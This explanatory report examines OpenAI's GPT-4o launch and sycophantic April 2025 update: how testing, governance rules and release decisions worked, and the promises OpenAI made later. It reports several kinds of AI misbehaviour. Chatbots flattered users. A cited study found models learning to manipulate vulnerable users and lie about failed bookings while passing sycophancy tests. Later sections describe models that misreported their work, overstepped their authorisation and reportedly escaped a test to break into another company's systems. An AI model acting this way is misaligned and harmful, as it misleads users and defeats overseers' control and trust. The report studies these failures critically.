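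The experiments exaggerate the choice a company faces, because they compared the flattering chatbot with one told to find people's behaviour unjustified, and people rarely enjoy being told that. A tactful model that presented both sides might have earned ratings close to the flattering one's. The researchers also asked people after a single session whether they would return, but did not track whether they did. The experiments are still good evidence that short-term ratings can reward a model for making people's judgement worse, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary use.

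Cheng and colleagues also found that eleven AI models from several companies endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the site's users had judged to be at fault, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Reddit's verdicts are a rough standard of right and wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms. But the tendency was widespread. One of the eleven models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before HH, so the thumbs signal probably strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already shared with its competitors.

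Some users do object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of what users write about sycophancy, describes people who felt manipulated, stopped having conversations with AI and used it only for practical tasks. Others were sure that the flattery was a business decision to keep them engaged. Users like these would eventually lower a sycophantic model's return rate, which gives a company some reason to avoid the problem. But a short test may end before they notice the flattery.

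### Why a small test misses a rare harm

Even if OpenAI had looked for serious harm in the A/B test, it might not have found any, because serious harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.07% of users show signs of a mental health crisis with the old version and 0.14% do with the new one. The first figure is plausible, because OpenAI said in October 2025 that hundreds of thousands of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 0.07% of 800 million weekly users would be 560,000 people.

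| Users in each arm of the test | Expected cases, old version | Expected cases, new version | What the result would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 14 | Within the range of chance |
| 100,000 | 70 | 140 | A clear difference, if anyone counts |

If the two versions were equally harmful, 21 cases would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 7 about one time in five. But the more harmful version would show no more cases than the old one in roughly 8% of tests with 10,000 users in each group. With 100,000 users in each group, equally harmful versions would produce a gap of 70 cases much less than once in 100,000 tests.

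Approval is far easier to measure than harm. Suppose 10,000 people use each version, and 5,000 of those with the old one return the next day, compared with 5,200 of those with the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 200. The same test could show that the new version was more popular without showing whether it was twice as dangerous. Among 500 million weekly users, the extra 0.07% would be 350,000 people.

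The sizes of OpenAI's test groups are not public, but even a small share of 500 million users could be more than 100,000 people, so sample size may not have been the main obstacle. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so a test of any size would have produced no count of cases to compare. A short test would also miss people whose crises developed later. Nobody has shown that HH raised the rate of such crises.

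Flattery, unlike a crisis, is common, so a company can measure it with a relatively small sample. If the old version flattered the user in 40% of its answers to personal questions and the new version did so in 50%, a reviewer could detect the difference with about 400 conversations from each version.

### A model that flatters only some people

Measuring average flattery also has a weakness, which *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated six months before the HH release. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users.

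The researchers tried four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When simulated users said they were tempted by drugs or violence and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to claim that failed ticket bookings had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors.

The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The researchers had written background descriptions that made these users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Such a model would do very well in an A/B test, because 98% of users would get good answers and the rest would like the bad ones they got.

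Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, including tests from the 2023 Anthropic paper, didn't catch it either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip.

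Williams and colleagues did not use real users, and they chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. They call one of their four set-ups unrealistic. Their models were also much smaller than GPT-4o, and OpenAI combined users' ratings with other rewards, while the basic experiments used only ratings. The study shows that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce targeted harm and that ordinary tests can miss it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a commercial product.

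HH was less selective and flattered almost anyone. But ChatGPT's memory gives it the kind of information about a person that the simulated model used to choose its targets. To find targeted sycophancy, OpenAI would have to examine conversations with vulnerable users separately, because an average over all users would hide it.

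## Who had the authority to stop a launch?

OpenAI's chief executive and board of directors could have stopped both releases, but the people who raised doubts could not. In May 2024 the safety staff at least had written rules on where to send bad test results and which rating would block a release. Those rules did not cover a model's personality, so the testers who found the HH version slightly off in April 2025 had no rule to invoke.

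### The rules in May 2024

The GPT-4o launch came under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company had published on 18 December, nearly five months earlier. It divides the work among four parties:

- The Preparedness team ran the tests, kept a scorecard of risks and sent a monthly report to the other three.
- The Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, judged the evidence and recommended what to do.
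- OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive "or a person designated by them", made the decision.
- The board of directors could review that decision, reverse it or order a different course.

Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Preparedness team when OpenAI announced the rules, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*.

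The Safety Advisory Group had little independent power. The leadership appointed its members and chair after consulting the board, and members served one-year terms that the leadership could renew. The chair had the final say within the group. The leadership could also decide without the group, and OpenAI specified that the group could not "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging debate. OpenAI expected the group's recommendations to cause as little disruption as safety allowed, and called pausing deployment a "potentially necessary" last resort.

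A sensible argument for this arrangement is that a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a panel, which may block a product for months by stalling and never have to defend a decision. But outsiders can hold that person responsible only if they know who it was, and OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly who gave final approval for GPT-4o.

### How firm was the "medium" limit?

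One rule banned the release of any model that still rated above medium after safety measures, and it appeared to leave the leadership no choice. Taken literally, it gave the testers a kind of veto, because the launch would have had to wait if they had rated GPT-4o high and the company had found no way to lower the rating.

However, the rating had to pass through the same people. The team made its case to the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair forwarded it to the leadership with proposed next steps. OpenAI gives "approving a change to the Scorecard" as an example. The chief executive could apparently reject a high rating he thought was mistaken, and the limit would then not apply. Only the board could overrule him, and OpenAI promised to send the directors the documents without waiting for them to ask.

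OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical case about persuasion. The team rates a newly trained model as high risk, the chair accepts the evidence, the leadership agrees, and the board lets the decision stand. OpenAI then holds the model back until its safeguards reduce the rating to medium, and an outside auditor checks the result if a qualified one is available. Everyone in the example agrees, so it doesn't show what would happen in a dispute.

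According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher decided after the launch that GPT-4o might deserve a high rating for persuasion. Under the framework, a finding like that belonged in the team's report to the Safety Advisory Group, and the group's chair would have sent a copy of the case to the board. The team could also have asked for a fast track if it thought a severe risk was developing quickly.

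OpenAI blamed a flawed method for the higher ratings, but nobody has reported whether the Safety Advisory Group examined the researcher's evidence or whether the directors heard about it. If they did, records should exist, because OpenAI had committed to documenting its reports and decisions. The plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to request those records, which could show whether the limit worked when someone inside the company thought GPT-4o had crossed it.

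### The rules in April 2025

OpenAI revised the rules on 15 April 2025, nine days before HH began to reach users. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the chain of authority almost unchanged but narrows what the rules cover.

| | May 2024 launch | April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person he designates | The same |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, which cannot hold up a decision | The same |
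| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee does the overseeing |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Limit on release | Only models rated medium or lower after safety measures | A model with high capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
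| When to test an existing model again | As often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability | When a change gives it a plausible chance of reaching a new danger threshold |

The Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments for a summit in Paris that February. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, the month it launched GPT-4o, so the committee could have had little or no part in that launch.

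In the 2025 version, OpenAI is blunter about the leadership's power, which includes "accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions". The company writes that a highly capable model "must have" adequate safeguards before release, but the leadership ultimately decides whether they are adequate.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework allows, demands or discourages, and reaches the conclusion in its title. That conclusion is harsh, but the framework's clauses on authority support it, since each recommendation goes to someone who may reject it. OpenAI could reply that any voluntary policy has this weakness, because the executives who adopt a policy can also change it.

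The revision lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and report suspected breaches of the framework, which OpenAI promises to investigate. The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers unclear cases. OpenAI had planned to hold safety drills at least once a year, partly to see how its emergency responses would stand up to "the pressures of our business or our culture". It gave these drills lower priority and said it would rely on continuous red teaming instead.

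### Why the rules did not reach HH

HH was a retrained version of a model that OpenAI had already assessed. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it found to be below the high threshold, it ordinarily requires no further safety measures unless it has reason to think the new version is significantly more capable. HH was meant to be better at science and coding, but nobody has suggested that it was close to being able to help someone build a weapon, so the Safety Advisory Group probably never considered it.

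Even a full review under the framework would not have looked for the harm a flattering chatbot does to people one at a time, often over weeks, because the rules still covered only harm on a catastrophic scale. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new with advanced AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list shortly before HH, but HH would probably have passed even if OpenAI had kept the category. Under the older rules, a model rated high in persuasion only if it could match a "country-wide change agent", someone able to shift opinion across a whole nation, whereas HH mostly agreed with what people already believed.

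OpenAI wrote that it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec and usage rules, and that it was still studying its models' "relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. HH broke the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, but no one was formally responsible for stopping a release that broke the Model Spec.

The older framework let any team make a case for changing it, and a worried employee might have used this. OpenAI had also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that it had not yet listed. One of the framework's sample tests involved long conversations with a digital "friend", although it measured changes in political opinion. After some red teamers grew attached to the voice mode in 2024, someone could have proposed emotional dependence as a new category. There is no public sign that anyone did, and it would have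 been hard to show that the danger was catastrophic.

OpenAI has conceded most of this. It wrote after the rollback that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the risks it tracked. A bad result on a misuse test could block the release, but when the vibe checkers objected to HH, the company had no threshold to apply and no rule for whose opinion counted more. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

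Informal objections may still have had some effect. In 2020 OpenAI's staff argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, had tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues thought that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report the episode, do not claim that the warnings caused the split.

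### Who decided?

The Washington Post article in the Sun Journal attributes the May 2024 date to "OpenAI's leaders" and names only Mira Murati among those who agreed to the fallback plan. She reportedly refused the safety teams more time, though she had granted delays before. Anyone who can grant or refuse a delay has launch authority in practice. This would be consistent with Altman having designated her to decide, as the framework allowed, but no public record shows that he did.

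The plaintiffs have not yet supported their allegation that Altman personally overruled the safety staff. Under the company's own rules, the launch decision belonged to him or to someone he had chosen, so he was formally responsible even if Murati alone refused the delay. Courts may treat formal responsibility and personal involvement very differently, especially when considering whether he is personally liable.

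Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, is the only executive anyone has connected with running the April 2025 update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that he was overseeing it. Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and was on the team that released ChatGPT a few months later. He told the reporters that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that some colleagues had asked why usage mattered.

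So the executive in charge of the update came from the side of the company that cared most about the metrics HH did well on. That doesn't show that he overruled the testers, because he could have overseen the update without having the final say on its release. The reporters don't name the person who did, and OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model".

No public document appears to identify who made the final decision. Turley may have had the authority himself, or he may have taken the question to Altman or another executive. A group may also have discussed it and gradually moved towards release without any one person feeling that the choice was theirs, in which case nobody would have had a clear duty to ask the testers what they meant. The 2025 framework doesn't help here, because it gives the chief executive "go/no-go" power only over the deployments it covers.

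### Testimony about other models

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024 over its change from a charity to a for-profit business. At the trial in spring 2026, witnesses testified under oath about how OpenAI had handled safety reviews of earlier models. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case was about the company's structure and charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the witnesses were right about the reviews.

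Murati's testimony is the most important. In a recorded deposition that the court played on 6 May, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, the internal panel that reviewed models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

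Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões* (2026).

*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, relying on the New Yorker, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, not GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, before the Preparedness Framework existed. Florida's lawyers probably mean the same episode when they write that Altman misreported legal advice about a review, although they say he was speaking to OpenAI's president.

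Murati took part in both conversations and testified under oath. She cannot know what Altman believed, and he may have misunderstood something a lawyer told him. She also runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she did not present herself as a safety whistleblower, and told the court that her criticism was entirely about management. She complained that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to a Khaleej Times report of the trial.

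Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. When he put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. Schizer was taking Molo's facts as given, so his answer is not evidence for them. Murati's account supports the claim that Altman misdescribed the legal advice much more strongly than the claim that nobody reviewed the model.

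In an earlier case, GPT-4 reached users in India through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before the deployment safety board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A release through a partner can bypass review without anyone at OpenAI choosing to skip it. TechCrunch counts the incident among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman in November 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified about OpenAI's approach to safety, conceded to the company's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" it was better than that of Musk's AI company.

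Testifying on 12 May, Altman rejected Musk's charge that he had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His testimony addressed Musk's main complaint but not Murati's.

Both episodes came before the rules that governed GPT-4o, and there are signs that the process improved. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). The testimony still points to a weakness that tests cannot fix. Before a panel can review a model, someone has to accept that it needs a review, and in 2023 an executive could apparently dismiss that question by citing a lawyer. OpenAI partly fixed this in 2025 by giving the Safety Advisory Group the final say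 on unclear cases, but that change would not have helped with HH, which few people at the company would have considered unclear.

### Could the board have used its power?

When OpenAI published the first framework, news reports stressed that the board had the final say. A month earlier, the board had used its greatest power and fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It took him back within days under pressure from investors and employees.

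Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who removed Altman, testified that she and her colleagues had come to doubt that the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. After the firing, she said, they heard that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner testified that safety became less of a priority once OpenAI had a for-profit arm, Courthouse News reported.

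Both women have reason to defend a decision that failed, and neither was on the board when GPT-4o came out. Still, later directors must have learned from the episode how hard it was to act against Altman. But reversing a launch is much less drastic than firing a chief executive, so they might have been willing to do it for a strong enough reason.

The directors would also have needed to hear about the problem in time. Their complaint in 2023 was largely that Altman did not keep them informed, and the framework's promise to send them documents automatically was a reasonable remedy, but it applied only to the risks in the framework. For HH there may have been no report to send, and a committee that oversees major releases had little reason to look at an update that the company considered too subtle to announce. Nobody has reported that the board tried to delay or reverse either release.

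### The two releases compared

| | May 2024 launch | April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Safety staff who wanted more time, and a member of the preparedness team who said that time would be tight | Some of the expert testers, from the Model Behavior team |
| What they warned about | The time for testing; many expected the model to pass | The model's manner, and perhaps sycophancy by name |
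| Through which channel | Talks with Murati and other leaders, and a notice to the Safety Advisory Group | The vibe check and a Slack channel |
| Who decided | Formally Altman or his delegate; Murati reportedly refused a delay | "We", according to OpenAI; Turley oversaw the update |
| Could the warners block the release? | No, though a high risk rating would have blocked it if the leadership had accepted the rating | No, and no test result could have done it for them, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
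| Kind of evidence | Press reports, mostly from anonymous sources | A company admission, with press reports that add detail |

The people who raised warnings in 2024 were closer to having real power, because their tests could produce a result that OpenAI's rules required it to act on. But OpenAI set no minimum time for testing or for the Safety Advisory Group's review, so its leadership could follow every rule about ratings and still give the testers only a week.

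The testers in 2025 had time to form an opinion, but OpenAI had no rule for how it had to respond. They would not have needed a veto if they had had the right to hold a release for a few days, until someone answered their objection in writing. The staff who asked for more time in May 2024 could have used the same right, although a delay would have hurt the company more that week because Google's conference was a day away. Both versions of OpenAI's framework ruled out any such power for its Safety Advisory Group.

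## What did OpenAI promise to change, and has it done so?

OpenAI promised changes after both releases. None of them gives a worried tester the right to hold a release, but several would have made the warnings of 2024 and 2025 harder to disregard. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said in July 2024 that the company had committed to allowing more time for safety tests, according to the Washington Post article in the Sun Journal. OpenAI published a longer list of changes on 2 May 2025, a week after it finished releasing HH.

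| Promise | Made in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More time for safety testing | July 2024 | Broken by April 2025, according to press reports |
| Tests for sycophancy before release | May 2025 | Kept for GPT-5, not checkable since |
| Bad behaviour can block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | May 2025 | Partly kept |
| More weight for hands-on testers in the final decision | May 2025 | Not checkable from outside |
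| An opt-in "alpha" test with volunteers, in some cases | May 2025 | Not checkable from outside |
| An explanation of known limitations with each update | May 2025 | Partly kept |

Some of these promises leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Held gave no number of days, and OpenAI planned the alpha test only "in some cases". It committed more firmly to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A ...".

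### More time for testing

Nine months after Held's promise, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Goldbach (2025), in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, reproduces the article, which relies on eight people familiar with the tests. They said some testers had less than a week to check o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release within days. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said they found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

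OpenAI replied that its tests took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. This may be a fair defence of the testing, but Held had promised more time for it, and OpenAI used less.

The fairest comparison is with the single week testers had for GPT-4o. Some o3 testers had less time, though others may have had longer. Automation helps most with dangers that a company already knows how to test for. A script can run thousands of hacking puzzles overnight, but a danger that surfaces after two months seems more likely to be found by people exploring.

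The same sources said OpenAI had neglected an earlier commitment to test customised versions of its models. Testers retrain a model on specialist data, such as virology, to see how dangerous it could become if misused. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, gave such a result only for GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed way to run these tests and that it was open about its methods.

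Testers had also worked on near-final versions that OpenAI changed before release. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical" to the released models. Nobody outside the company can judge whether that is true, and the same doubt applies to GPT-4o's launch. HH showed that further training can change a model's manner a great deal, although it probably changes what the model knows about viruses much less.

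In December 2025, executives again overruled employees who wanted to delay a launch, this time of GPT-5.2. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted, the employees wanted time to improve the model. The article mentions no safety objection, so this wasn't a second breach of Held's promise. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that spreading ChatGPT widely didn't conflict with doing ambitious research, but the article includes no company response about the requested delay.

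In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* described safety warnings that two employees had emailed to top executives months earlier. They were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. That July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

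The reporters saw messages from the exchange, so this is better evidence than the anonymous recollections of the 2024 launch. "Ignored" is slightly unfair, since the executives did reply, but they put the release date first, as Mira Murati reportedly had when the safety teams asked her for more time in 2024. The two employees complained about supervision during the tests, not their length, so Held's promise covers their case only loosely. Still, executives trying to give testers more time would probably not have answered that way.

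OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. The newspaper discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

### Tests for sycophancy

OpenAI did much better on its promise to test for flattery. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model on 7 August, contains results from two kinds of sycophancy test. In one, OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of realistic messages that might draw out a bad reply. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4o scored 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its slower reasoning version.

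In the other test, OpenAI measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5's fast version than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

The A/B measurement is the more important advance. By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring flattery in the kind of test that HH had won, so a popular model that flattered people would have had a bad result alongside its good ones.

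OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This targets the cause of the problem, but it makes the published scores harder to trust, because a model may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. Steven Adler had raised this worry after HH. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it used the same grader for training and testing, or say how often GPT-4o flattered people. A fall of 75% means more if GPT-4o did so in one reply in five than in one in a thousand.

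Outside researchers have found improvements too, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 had only learned to score well with OpenAI's grader. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but that it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's Hannah Wong replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

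The M.I.T. lab that had worked with OpenAI on emotional attachment found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated crises. The model still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to a chatbot.

The Wall Street Journal described newer comparisons on 10 October 2026, according to a summary by Digital Trends. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2, whose release staff had wanted to delay, was still substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These studies are good evidence that newer models treat vulnerable people better, but weaker evidence about everyday flattery, such as praise for a poor business plan.

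OpenAI hasn't consistently published its own measure of everyday flattery. When it gave ChatGPT new default models in August 2026, its safety document for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), had no section on sycophancy. The document does include tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which simulated users press the model over many exchanges. These may be more useful than a sycophancy score, since GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long conversations. But a model could pass all of them and still overpraise users' writing.

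The newer tests grew out of OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts in 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October cut by 65 to 80% the replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI has since consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a further test, which covers ordinary talk about relationships and stress as well as crises. That test may catch some of what a sycophancy score would. Unless OpenAI publishes sycophancy scores for each new default model, outsiders can't tell whether it still checks for flattery before every release.

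### Keeping and retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI describes a much smaller repair to GPT-4o itself. After the rollback, it adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledges that system prompt changes have "a more limited impact" than post-training. In the months before GPT-5, ChatGPT users may therefore have had little protection from the flaw OpenAI had just apologised for.

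After users protested at losing GPT-4o, OpenAI kept offering it to paying customers for about six months, even though it had published a test in which GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement. When OpenAI retired the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of users, so the number may have been several times higher.

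There is a decent argument for having kept the model, since these customers were choosing one they knew, and suddenly withdrawing it can hurt people who have come to depend on it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend. One user wrote of the model, "He understood." The argument is weaker for people with delusions, who may be the most attached to a chatbot that confirms their beliefs and the least able to judge its effect.

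Retiring GPT-4o protected people still using it in ChatGPT, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI keeps its promises, because the company had not promised to withdraw the model. Altman had said the retirement date would depend partly on how many people were using it. Some users responded to the retirement by building their own copies with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI still sold to developers.

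### Can bad behaviour stop a launch?

The August 2026 update is an awkward case for OpenAI's firmest promise. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the new GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the company's safety rules in 90.1% of its messages, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. The share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from about 3% to about 10%. OpenAI called the decline in compliance statistically significant but released the model anyway, explaining that its online experiments had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

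That looks a lot like what OpenAI had said it would not do, since a proxy measurement had got worse and the company relied on a trial with real users. But there are important differences from April 2025. The online experiments counted harmful replies, whereas the trial of HH mainly measured popularity. The simulated conversations were deliberately hard, so the 10% doesn't describe ordinary use. The new model also did better on them than the May 2026 default, which scored 85.2%.

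A small trial can easily miss a rare harm, which is the weak point in OpenAI's defence. OpenAI doesn't say how large the experiment was or how many conversations about self-harm it included. Without those figures, "no increase" could mean that the model was safe or that the experiment was too small to detect an increase.

The results also appear to conflict with a figure in the Journal's October report. OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In its August document, the new default models scored about 90 or 91%. The 99% presumably comes from a different test or a later model, so it may not be comparable with the August figures.

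OpenAI's decision a few weeks later to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it now holds models back for bad behaviour. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 and add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September it shelved the release because internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

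Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had become better at finishing difficult jobs where earlier models gave up, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles without also making it overstep. OpenAI gave up these gains by holding the model back shortly before its annual developer conference, whereas in April 2025 it had accepted a flaw in GPT-4o's behaviour to keep that update's gains.

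The two cases differ somewhat. OpenAI had listed deception among the problems that could block a launch, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra does honour the promise. But a model that exceeds its permissions is a security risk as well as badly behaved, and OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny for models that had done this. It had also recently paused training and testing of its most capable systems wherever they used outside tools. It therefore had strong reasons to be cautious, whatever it had promised the year before. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would hold back a popular model whose only fault was excessive praise.

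It is also unclear how much the hands-on testers' opinions counted. The New York Times attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised, while Rai and Digital Trends attribute it to internal tests. Both may be true, since researchers run the tests. OpenAI doesn't publish what its hands-on testers think of each model or how often their doubts have changed a decision, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept its promise to give their opinions more weight.

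### Alpha tests and known limitations

An alpha test might well have caught the problem with HH. People who volunteer to give direct feedback on an unfinished model probably have more in common with the vocal users who mocked HH than with those who liked it in the A/B test, and they can describe a fault in words instead of clicking thumbs up or down. But if many of the volunteers had been devoted GPT-4o fans, they might have asked for a warmer model than the one they were testing.

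OpenAI planned the alpha phase only for some cases, so it could run one very rarely and still keep its word. For GPT-5 and the August 2026 update, it describes A/B tests and online experiments, in which the company rather than the user normally decides who gets the new version. It may also have consulted volunteers without announcing it.

OpenAI's record on disclosing known limitations is easier to check, and it is mixed. The August 2026 document is probably close to what the company had in mind. OpenAI published it the same day it released a new default model, and disclosed the worse self-harm result and weaker scores for gore and sexual content. Its 2025 release notes on HH gave users nothing comparable. The August document also listed the scores of the May and June 2026 updates beside the new ones, so readers could see that a later version isn't always safer than an earlier one.

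At other times the explanation came late. OpenAI released the October 2025 update on the 3rd but didn't publish the addendum with its safety results until the 27th. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. Six days later, the company expanded the card's account of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures did not show the model would be reliable in every setting. Users would have benefited from reading that on the first day, though correcting the document openly was better than leaving it unchanged.

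### Pressure to grow

Two memos from late 2025 pushed OpenAI staff back towards the measurements that had favoured HH. This broke none of the company's promises, because it had never promised to stop pursuing growth or training on users' approval.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange that spring, over the sycophancy crisis.

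Hannah Wong said OpenAI aims to help users "thrive" and pays attention to whether they come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Her explanation is probably right for most people, but OpenAI's own study with M.I.T. had found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. A target for the number of daily users therefore also needs a measure of whether people are returning for bad reasons.

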